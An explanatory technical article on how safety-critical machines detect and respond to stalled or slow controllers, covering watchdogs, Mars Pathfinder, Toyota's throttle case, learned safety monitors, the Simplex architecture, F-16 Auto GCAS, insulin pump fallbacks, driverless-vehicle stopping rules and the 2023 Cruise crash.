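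If nothing limits how long messages or computing steps take, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of computers reaches a common decision when even one of them may crash. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg attribute this previously proved result essentially to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from one that is "very slow". They showed that the computers can still reach a decision with the help of failure detectors that sometimes make mistakes.

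"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" describes detectors of crashed programs by two properties. Completeness means that a detector eventually suspects every program that has crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. In one simple design, each program regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If a message is late, the receiver suspects the sender. If the message then arrives, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that sender. In many practical systems, the false suspicions eventually stop.

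A failure detector that only "eventually" suspects a crashed controller is poorly suited to a moving machine, because it may do so after the collision. If its timeout grows after every mistake, the timeout can also become longer than the time available to react. Chandra and Toueg point out that if a detector keeps failing, the computers may never decide, but they will never reach conflicting decisions. That is acceptable for a database that can wait, but a car travelling at 50 km/h may crash before a decision is made.

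A real-time system has an easier problem in one respect, because a monitor with a reliable clock only has to establish that a command is late. A braking command that comes too late to prevent a collision is a failure whether the controller is slow or has crashed. But the monitor still can't tell whether the controller will recover, and a slow controller might send the motors an old command after the fallback has taken over. Chandra and Toueg mention a system called Isis that forced any program it wrongly suspected of crashing to crash. A watchdog that restarts the computer has a similar effect, because it ends the slow computation before it can produce a command.

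### What a watchdog misses

A program can reset its watchdog on time while the machine acts on old information or an important task has stopped. These are common examples:

| Fault | Why the watchdog does not trigger | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop resends an old action | The loop still runs every cycle | The age of the observation behind each action |
| The camera image is frozen | The model still produces an answer every cycle | A timestamp or counter added by the camera |
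| The supervisor works but the model's task has died | The supervisor still resets the timer | A separate check on each task |

A sequence counter increases by one with each new message. If the receiver gets messages 41, 42 and 42, one is a repeat, and if it gets 41 and 43, one is missing. The counter doesn't show how old the messages are, so it can't detect a steady stream that arrives in order but a second late. Detecting that delay requires a timestamp on each message and sender and receiver clocks that agree.

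The camera has to timestamp each image when it captures it, and the software must carry that timestamp through to the final command. If the computer instead adds the timestamp when it reads the image from memory, a frozen image will appear new every time. Comparing successive images can also help detect a freeze, because sensor noise normally makes two raw images differ slightly even when the scene is still.

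The last program before the motors should check the age of the observation, since any earlier check would miss later delays. This matters especially for robots that execute action chunks. If π0.5 hangs at the start of a 2.5 s chunk, an age limit of 500 ms stops the arm about two seconds before the chunk runs out. The limit has to be higher than the normal age of the later actions in a chunk, or the robot will stop constantly.

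To detect a task that has stopped while the supervisor is still running, Ganssle gives each task a counter that it increments every time it runs. The supervisor regularly checks that each count is between a minimum and a maximum, sets the counts back to zero, and only then resets the watchdog. A task that runs every 50 ms should reach a count of about 20 in one second.

However, checking once a second would be too slow for the car. Suppose the minimum count is 18 and the task stops after 0.9 s, just after its 18th run. The first check passes, and the second comes 1.1 s after the task stopped, by which time a car at 50 km/h has gone another 15 m. To detect the stall within 250 ms, the supervisor would have to check roughly every 100 ms, and a working task runs only about twice in that time. A single late run can then look like a stall, so the designer again has to choose between false alarms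 and delay.

Watchdogs can also hide recurring faults. Ganssle describes a product that became slow to respond because its watchdog was restarting the processor up to several thousand times a second. Each restart was too quick for anyone to notice. *Watchdog Timers* (Murphy and Barr, 2001) recommends counting the restarts and stopping them after a fixed number, since broken hardware could otherwise make a system restart forever.

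### The restarts of Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began restarting itself. The best-known account, *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), summarizes a talk by David Wilner of Wind River, which made the spacecraft's operating system. Eight days later Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team, sent out a correction, which appears on Jones's website.

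The computer exchanged data with its instruments in a fixed cycle eight times a second. One task set up the next exchange and another distributed the data from the last one. In every cycle, each checked that the other had finished. On Mars, the distribution task sometimes had to wait for a lock held by the low-priority weather-instrument task. Several medium-priority tasks then kept the processor busy, so the weather task couldn't run and release the lock. When the next exchange was due, the set-up task found that the distribution task had not finished, treated this as a missed hard deadline and restarted the computer.

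This fault is called priority inversion, because medium-priority tasks delay a high-priority one. The team corrected it by turning on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The check had worked because the set-up task had a higher priority than all the tasks involved in the inversion. The same fault could have kept a low-priority task from running the check.

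Jones wrote that each restart lost data, but according to Reeves, the spacecraft kept the data it had already collected and postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. Restarting was therefore tolerable for a lander stationary on Mars, but it didn't remove the cause, and the restarts continued until the team changed the software.

The two accounts also differ on what happened before the landing. In Jones's version, the engineers had seen one or two unexplained restarts in testing and decided a hardware glitch was probably to blame. Reeves agreed they had seen the problem but denied that they had considered it unimportant. They could not reproduce it, gave priority to the landing software and ran out of time. They had tested the highest data rates they expected, but the rates on Mars were higher. Jones and Reeves both credit detailed recordings of the software's activity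 for the diagnosis. The team used these to reproduce the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours, whereas a watchdog alone would have shown only that a task was late.

### The dispute over Toyota's watchdog

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry accelerated out of control, killing one woman and injuring another. Michael Barr, who co-wrote the 2001 article on watchdogs, had examined the car's software as an expert for the plaintiffs. He testified that a single altered bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He also said the watchdog could not detect this, because a hardware timer triggered a routine that reset the watchdog whether or not the main tasks were running. Ganssle warns against this arrangement because such routines can keep working after everything else has crashed.

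NASA had reached a different conclusion about the cars in 2011, after a ten-month study for the US road-safety regulator. Its engineers reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the reported high-speed incidents, but said this did not prove that such a fault could not occur. Barr said that he had been able to study the software in more depth, and that NASA had wrongly believed the main processor's memory could correct altered bits.

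Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash, and it settled the case before the jury decided on punitive damages. Barr thought a software fault was more likely than not the cause, but he had no direct record of one. The source code is confidential, so independent engineers can't easily check his description of it. The case is therefore weak evidence that a dead task caused a fatal crash. However, the design flaw he described exists in other systems, and engineers can test for it by killing each task and checking whether the watchdog triggers.

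### Monitors that are themselves learned models

Timers can detect a late command but not a dangerous one, so researchers are also training models to monitor what robots do. These monitors add delay too. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct safety decision may have no effect if it takes too long to compute.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun et al., 2026) tested monitors on 438 videos of household robots in dangerous situations, such as handling hot or sharp objects. It set the deadline for stepping in at 200 ms before an accident becomes unavoidable. The paper's own monitor, HD-Guard, uses a fast model to label each image as safe, uncertain or dangerous. A dangerous image triggers an immediate stop, while an uncertain one goes to a larger model that reasons for longer.

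Pu and colleagues write that hazards in changing surroundings typically unfold within a second, but HD-Guard took 3.10 s on average to respond. The fast model took 3.07 s on its own, so the large model was not the main reason for the delay. Pu and colleagues note that the fast model can process up to ten images a second, but that is its throughput, and each answer can still come seconds late. HD-Guard also takes only one image a second when everything looks safe, to save computing power.

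Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard partly makes up for this delay because it tends to flag hazards early, by 2.39 s on average. That still leaves 0.7 s of the delay, and the timing varied widely between cases. HD-Guard's warning fell between the start of the hazard and the deadline in only 15% of the videos. In 25% it came before the hazard had begun, and in 32% no warning came before the accident. Every video contained a hazard, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would stop a robot that was operating safely. HD-Guard still scored higher on safety than its fast model alone, with 25 out of 100 compared with 18. Another model, Qwen3-Omni, took 6.25 s and scored 19.

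A safety filter checks each action before the robot executes it. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one that enforces written rules such as "avoid the wine bottle". If the filter predicts that an action will break the rule, it generates up to 200 alternatives and, from those it predicts to be safe, picks the one closest to the original. This took about 220 ms, more than four times the 50 ms available at 20 cycles a second.

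The simulator waited for the filter, so the delay didn't affect the results. In a block-picking task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a forbidden collision from 76% to 46%, but cut task success from 100% to 40%. On a real robot, the arm would have kept moving, or stood still, for more than four cycles while the filter searched for a safe action.

A simpler version skips the search and switches directly to an action from a policy trained for safety. It took 43 ms, including 42 ms to process the images and the written rule. In the block task it was about as safe as the slower version, with collisions in 44% of runs, but its success rate at stacking three blocks fell from 52% to 33%.

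The 43 ms is an average over 100 steps on a data-centre GPU, so it doesn't guarantee that every step will meet the 50 ms limit. The filter also supervised a simple hand-written policy that took less than 0.5 ms. A VLA model running on the same GPU could slow the filter down.

A timer can detect a stall by comparing a timestamp with a clock, which takes almost no computation and doesn't require a learned model. A learned monitor can detect problems that a timer can't, such as an arm about to knock over a bottle, but it needs its own timeout. If the robot continues whenever it receives no warning, a stalled monitor will let every action through.

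## Choosing the fallback that takes over

When a watchdog triggers, the machine is usually still moving, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do next. The table lists the main options, from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Response | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command | The gap lasts a cycle or two, or the command is to hold a position | The command is to accelerate or turn |
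| Finish the stored plan | The plan ends in a safe state and the surroundings have not changed | Someone has moved into the path, or the plan ends in mid-movement |
| Slow down | The machine is stable at any speed and nothing is approaching it | The machine needs speed to stay up, or traffic is close behind |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | That controller can still recover from the present state | The handover comes too late, or the same fault has disabled both controllers |
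| Cut the power | The machine comes to rest and stays there | The machine needs power to stay upright or airborne |

Keeping the last command active can be safe or dangerous, depending on how the controller commands the motors. If an arm's last command was a target position, the arm stops when it gets there. If the command was to move at 0.5 m/s, the arm keeps going until it hits something. Finishing an action chunk is also risky, because the last action may leave the arm in mid-air holding a full cup.

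Cutting the power works for a fixed arm with brakes that close when the current stops, though its gripper may drop what it is holding. A walking robot would fall over, and an aircraft can't rely on this option. In 2023, a US Air Force F-16C crashed in a field in South Korea after it partially lost power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*).

### The Simplex architecture

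A simpler controller can respond to new sensor readings, which a repeated command or a stored plan cannot. The standard way to organise the handover is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe, proposes a command.
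2. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, computes its own command, such as full braking.
3. A monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the machine, and checks whether the simple controller could still keep it safe from there.
4. If it could, a switch sends the proposed command to the motors. If not, or if no command has arrived in time, the switch sends the simple controller's command.

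The safety proof covers only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that a team can therefore replace the neural network without repeating the proof. They advise against this architecture if a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and can fail too.

The monitor's check depends on two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within the recoverable set from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 m) from a wall at 100 mph (161 km/h). Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it is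 not recoverable. For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ towards it and braking deceleration $a$, the two sets are

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(d,v) : d \ge 0\} \qquad \mathcal{R} = \left\{(d,v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}\right\}$$

### Switching before the last moment

The car in the braking example is going 50 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s², so the edge of its recoverable set is 16.1 m from the wall. If the monitor waited until the car reached that point, the switch would take 100 ms and the brakes another 200 ms to take hold. Even if nothing had stalled, the car would hit the wall at about 25 km/h.

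A stall needs a larger margin, because the car also moves while the monitor waits for an output that doesn't come. The distance at which the simple controller has to take over is

$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\,(t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{brake}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the monitor checks the car's state every 50 ms and needs 250 ms to detect a stall. With the switch and the brakes, the delays add up to 600 ms, during which the car travels 8.3 m. The monitor therefore has to start braking 24.4 m from the wall, even if the main controller is working, because a stall after that point could cause a crash. If the main controller's last command might make the car accelerate at 2 m/s² until the brakes take hold, the distance rises to 27.7 m.

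The delays increase the distance by a larger proportion at low speeds. At 30 km/h they nearly double it, from 5.8 to 10.8 m, while at 100 km/h they add about a quarter.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to set the margin from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of one cycle. For the car, this margin covers only the 0.7 m travelled between two checks. That is enough if the main controller always responds, but not if it can stall.

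The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking rate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 32.4 m to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would let it get as close as 24.4 m to the wall, and after a stall it could hit the wall at 29 km/h.

For a car approaching a wall, a one-line formula gives the recoverable set. For more complex machines, engineers can either calculate the set in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback in every cycle. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a set calculated in advance is quick to check but often much smaller than it could be, and the calculation may be impossible for a machine with many moving parts. A simulation can cover more states and adapts more easily to new surroundings, but takes computing time and becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. It also has to end in a state where the machine can remain indefinitely,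 such as standing still for a car or flying in a holding circle for an aeroplane.

### Making a safe stop the default

In the example with the wall, detecting the stall took 250 ms. A car doesn't need to detect a stall if it stops by default when no new plan arrives. Pek and Althoff built such a system in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

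The main planner first proposes a motion based on what other road users will most likely do. The verification software then calculates everywhere they could legally go and finds the last moment at which the car could still avoid all those places. It keeps the proposed motion up to that moment and adds a fail-safe trajectory, in which the car brakes or swerves and ends in a safe state such as standing still. The car may follow the combined trajectory only once the software has verified it.

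Suppose the car is following a verified trajectory that continues normally for one second and then brakes to a stop. After 250 ms the software verifies a new trajectory of the same kind, which postpones the braking by 250 ms. If the planner then hangs, the car brakes one second after the last replacement. This happens whether the planner is slow or has stopped working, so this part of the system needs no timeout. The brake command could wait until the car is 18.9 m from the wall, because the only remaining delay is the 200 ms the brakes need to take hold.

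Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a safe trajectory. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either receives a newly verified trajectory or continues with the previous one, which ends safely.

They tested the system in 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one test, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that set random target speeds and weaved from side to side. This planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of another car without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In other tests, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in and a foam pedestrian whose movement was also simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 ms in these three scenarios.

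The proof assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its sensors' view and that other road users obey the law, apart from some individual violations that the prediction can include. The proof also depends on a working program to follow the stored trajectory. If that program runs on the same computer as the planner, one system crash can stop both. If a camera freezes, the software could keep verifying new trajectories against an old scene and postpone the braking each time, so the car also needs to check the age of its observations.

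Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, apply the same principle to machines in general. Their monitor stores a sequence of commands it has already checked, and runs that sequence if either of the machine's two controllers enters an infinite loop or checking a new sequence takes too long. Neither controller has to be verified in advance. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks flew the aircraft directly. With the monitor, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

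*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the principle to driving past places the car cannot see into. The car acts on an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step. Otherwise, it follows the fallback from the previous step.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (about 5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (about 2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

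Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human as the main controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. It always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The unconscious student was in effect a stalled controller, but Auto GCAS did not have to detect the loss of consciousness, because it only had to predict that the aircraft would soon be too close to the ground to recover.

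The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. It doesn't activate during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt it was necessary. From the pilots' ratings, the designers concluded that a manoeuvre isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an F-16 travels about 300 m in that time. The limit had to be this tight because a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off, as one pilot told researchers.

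Auto GCAS also checks its inputs and does not activate if a system it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying off is reasonable when a pilot is still flying, but a driverless car has nobody to take over, so it should treat the loss of its fallback as a reason to stop.

Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 incidents and 13 pilots saved. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it, but an unconscious pilot could not have. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause three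 quarters of F-16 deaths. The US Navy plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

### Insulin pumps that lose their sensor

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, but too much can lower their blood glucose dangerously. Control-IQ+, a program in Tandem Diabetes Care's insulin pumps, receives readings from a glucose sensor. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the background dose every five minutes, according to diaTribe. If it predicts a level above 180 mg/dL, it can also give an extra dose up to once an hour (Advocate Health, 2026). Tandem's *Restarting Basal Insulin Delivery if Control-IQ Technology Stops it* explains that the program can stop the background dose when it predicts a low level.

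Tandem Diabetes Care's *Gaps in the CGM Trend Graph with FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus* states that if the sensor loses its connection, Control-IQ+ continues to work for up to 20 minutes without readings. The pump then switches to doses preset for the patient until readings resume. The program makes one adjustment every five minutes, so it can make about four without new information. The pump thus uses two of the responses in the table, first continuing on old data and then handing over to a simpler controller.

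Stopping the pump altogether would be unsafe because the patient would soon lack insulin. Repeating the last dose could also be harmful if the program had just raised it to correct a high glucose level. The preset doses are a compromise, but they can't respond to glucose. If Control-IQ+ had stopped the insulin because it predicted a low level, the pump would restart it after 20 minutes with no reading to show whether the level had risen. Tandem tells users to check their blood glucose when readings are missing, so the fallback relies partly on the patient. This is workable because glucose changes over minutes, whereas a car at 50 km/h would leave no time for a passenger to help.

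### When the fallback makes things worse

A simple switch between controllers can flip back and forth many times a second. Suppose the monitor makes the car brake 24.4 m from the wall. The car soon slows enough to be well within the recoverable set, so the monitor returns control to the main controller, which accelerates again. This chatter wears out the brakes and jolts the passengers. To prevent it, the monitor can use a stricter threshold for switching back, such as 5 m more than the distance that triggered braking. It can also latch the fallback, keeping it in control until the car has stopped or a person has checked it. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control only when the system is both safe and stable.

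After a stall, the machine's physical state isn't enough to decide when the model should regain control. A restarted model could produce one command and hang again, so it should first deliver its outputs on time for a while. But a long lockout could keep the machine out of service for minutes after a half-second delay.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the sudden switch with a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands. The transition is smoother, but as with averaged action chunks, the mixed command may steer the machine into an obstacle that either controller alone would avoid. A gradual handover is less risky when the process is slow. Google's AI controller for data-centre cooling chooses new settings every five minutes. If it breaks a safety constraint, the plant moves smoothly to a neutral state, according to *Safety-first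 AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

A shared cause can disable both controllers at once. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the monitor. WeRide's backup system was exposed to the same launch delays that had slowed its main software. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the simple controller, monitor and switch on a separate FPGA. A separate chip helps protect the fallback from crashes and overload, but not from the failure of a camera or power supply that both controllers share. The fallback therefore needs at least one sensor and a power source of its own.

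Fallbacks also tend to have hidden faults, because they rarely run. The best protection is to keep them simple and use them often. Instead of computing the best escape for each situation, the F-16's designers chose one manoeuvre that they could verify in advance and that pilots already knew from training. Pek and Althoff's malicious planner forced the car to use its fail-safe trajectories repeatedly. Teams can also stop the main controller at random moments during tests, including while the machine is turning, carrying something or braking. Mehmood and colleagues instead check every fallback sequence while the machine is running, but their check depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves.

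### Avoiding needless interventions

A monitor that rejects every new command would satisfy Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem, but the machine would never do any work. A less cautious system can still interrupt the machine unnecessarily. Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich, then checked how often their system would have intervened. On the trip where it would have intervened most, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations (1.64%).

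About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following another car too closely. Most of the others occurred because the software did not include right-of-way rules, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the driver's path. In about a quarter of the unjustified cases, the program that calculates fail-safe trajectories did not find one. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately, but the driver behind might have.

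Better information about traffic rules would remove many of these interventions without reducing safety. Adding a second kind of fallback can also help. In Pek and Althoff's test with the vehicle that cut in, swerving could start one planning step, or 250 ms, later than braking, which gave the main planner more time. A version of the F-16 system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work and then use it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also describes designs that use several fallback controllers to reduce over-caution.

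Each added manoeuvre needs its own verification, and the monitor has to choose the right one when time is short. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers one after the other, the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the boundary.

The right amount of caution depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door. A door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, so its sensor can be very cautious, but a false alarm in a fighter can interrupt a mission and lead the pilot to switch off the protection.

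## Bringing a driverless vehicle to a safe stop

A driverless car's last fallback must end in a stop. The movement that stops the car is called the minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the stable, stopped state that follows is the minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard for these manoeuvres, sets the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way rather than the quickest. The car may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk, for example by stopping in a traffic lane.

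### What each kind of stop needs

The simplest manoeuvre in the standard is a straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. It needs little more than working brakes, but it suits only a fairly straight road. If the car travels a distance $d$ while braking on a bend of radius $R$, it ends up about $d^2/2R$ to one side of its proper path. A car braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² needs 24 m to stop. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, it drifts about 1.5 m, which is more than the 0.85 m that a car 1.8 m wide has on each side in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. Braking at 6 m/s² would cut the drift to 0.65 m and keep the car in its lane, but would give the driver behind less time to react.

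In an in-lane stop, the car also steers, so it needs working steering and a way to determine where the lane goes. It doesn't necessarily need a working planner, because it can follow a stored trajectory like Pek and Althoff's.

To stop on the shoulder, the car may have to cross a lane or a cycle path. It then needs sensors that cover the side and rear, software that predicts what other road users will do, and a computer fast enough to abandon the move if the gap closes. If it continues to a motorway exit or a car park, it needs almost everything it needs for normal driving.

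Safer stopping places take longer to reach. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h stops in its lane in 7 s. If it first takes 10 s to find a gap and change lanes, the stop takes 17 s. Driving to an exit 2 km away at 60 km/h takes two minutes. A backup computer or battery that lasts ten seconds is enough for the stop in the lane but not for the other two.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, built this relationship into its cars. It sorted malfunctions into five degraded states, which appear in an engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

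| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Work until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and steer clear of places such as junctions |
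| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brake quickly to a stop in its lane |

The car can reach the best stopping place only if it has lost very little of its capability. A car in state 5 stops wherever it is, which may be on an empty side street or on a fast road just past a bend.

To decide which manoeuvres are still possible, the car needs an up-to-date record of which subsystems are working. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) recommends that each driving mode, including degraded ones, have a "Minimum Equipment List" of the subsystems that must be free of faults. For a car with a learned planner, such a list should include computing time. A planner that takes a second to respond may have no fault in the usual sense, but it is too slow for merging across a busy lane.

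An automated driving system that has failed completely can't carry out any manoeuvre. ISO treats this case under a separate function, the failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle itself brakes to a controlled stop in its path.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways but still have a driver who can take over. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand for the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 s after the demand before beginning a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

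At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels 361 m during the ten-second wait and another 163 m while braking. The wait is reasonable if the software can keep driving, for instance when the motorway is about to end. A stalled controller can't drive for another ten seconds, so the regulation allows the car to begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, and to brake harder.

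On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, two sets of rules for automated vehicles, including those with no driver. Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of the participating countries object, it will not enter into force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected both sets of rules to come into force in about a month.

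The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which implies that the risk is lower than before but not necessarily as low as possible. They also distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, a car with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds.

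The rules specify when a car has to reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should stop, according to proposed guidance in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that runs the forum. Under this guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The guidance gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

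The rules also give manufacturers some choice in how they handle failures. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a June 2026 amendment to the global regulation, has the manufacturer describe how a feature responds to failures. The response can include a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or the removal of some automated functions. An earlier amendment from May, also titled *ADS* (2026), set a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157, in two annex entries that specify a fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

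UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to justify much of its own approach to stalls. ISO's standard is little help here because it leaves out methods for detecting failures. The reasons given in the standard are that too many different events can trigger a manoeuvre and that the industry has not agreed how to classify them.

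California changed its definition of the minimal risk condition in its 2026 rules. The old definition was a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when the system fails or the driver doesn't respond. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, now defines it in its *Express Terms* as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A faulty car driving slowly to its depot might have met the old definition, but it doesn't meet the new one until it stops. However, the new definition no longer requires the risk to be low, only that the purpose of stopping is to reduce it.

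California also changed what companies report from tests with a driver on board. They used to report every time the automated mode was switched off, even as a precaution. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they now report system failures only when the test driver takes over in response. This removes many routine events from the data, but the count also omits any stall that the car handles by itself.

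### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and the times below come from Exponent's report:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
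|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car, going 31 km/h, begins to send steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It begins to move again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Its traction control activates because her body is resisting the movement |
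| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state, which triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to its final stop |

During the second movement, the car dragged her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 12 km/h (7.7 mph). She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car's response to a collision depended on where it had been hit, which the software determined from the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was lying too close to the car for its lidar to detect more than one raised leg, so the software placed her at the car's side. The car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one.

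The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed there even after misjudging the impact. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. Together, the two errors caused the car to start pulling over. The woman's legs were visible to one side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

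It's less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Allowing for the delay in the brakes, Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had sent a braking command 0.78 s before the impact. The safety engineer Philip Koopman concludes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car had enough time. But she landed in the lane 0.78 s before the impact, so Exponent's calculation leaves no time for sensing or inference. The car would have had about two more seconds if it had started to respond when the Nissan hit her. Its software did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and her, although the paths it had predicted for both were consistent with one. Exponent thought that even a response to the first collision might not have been enough, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

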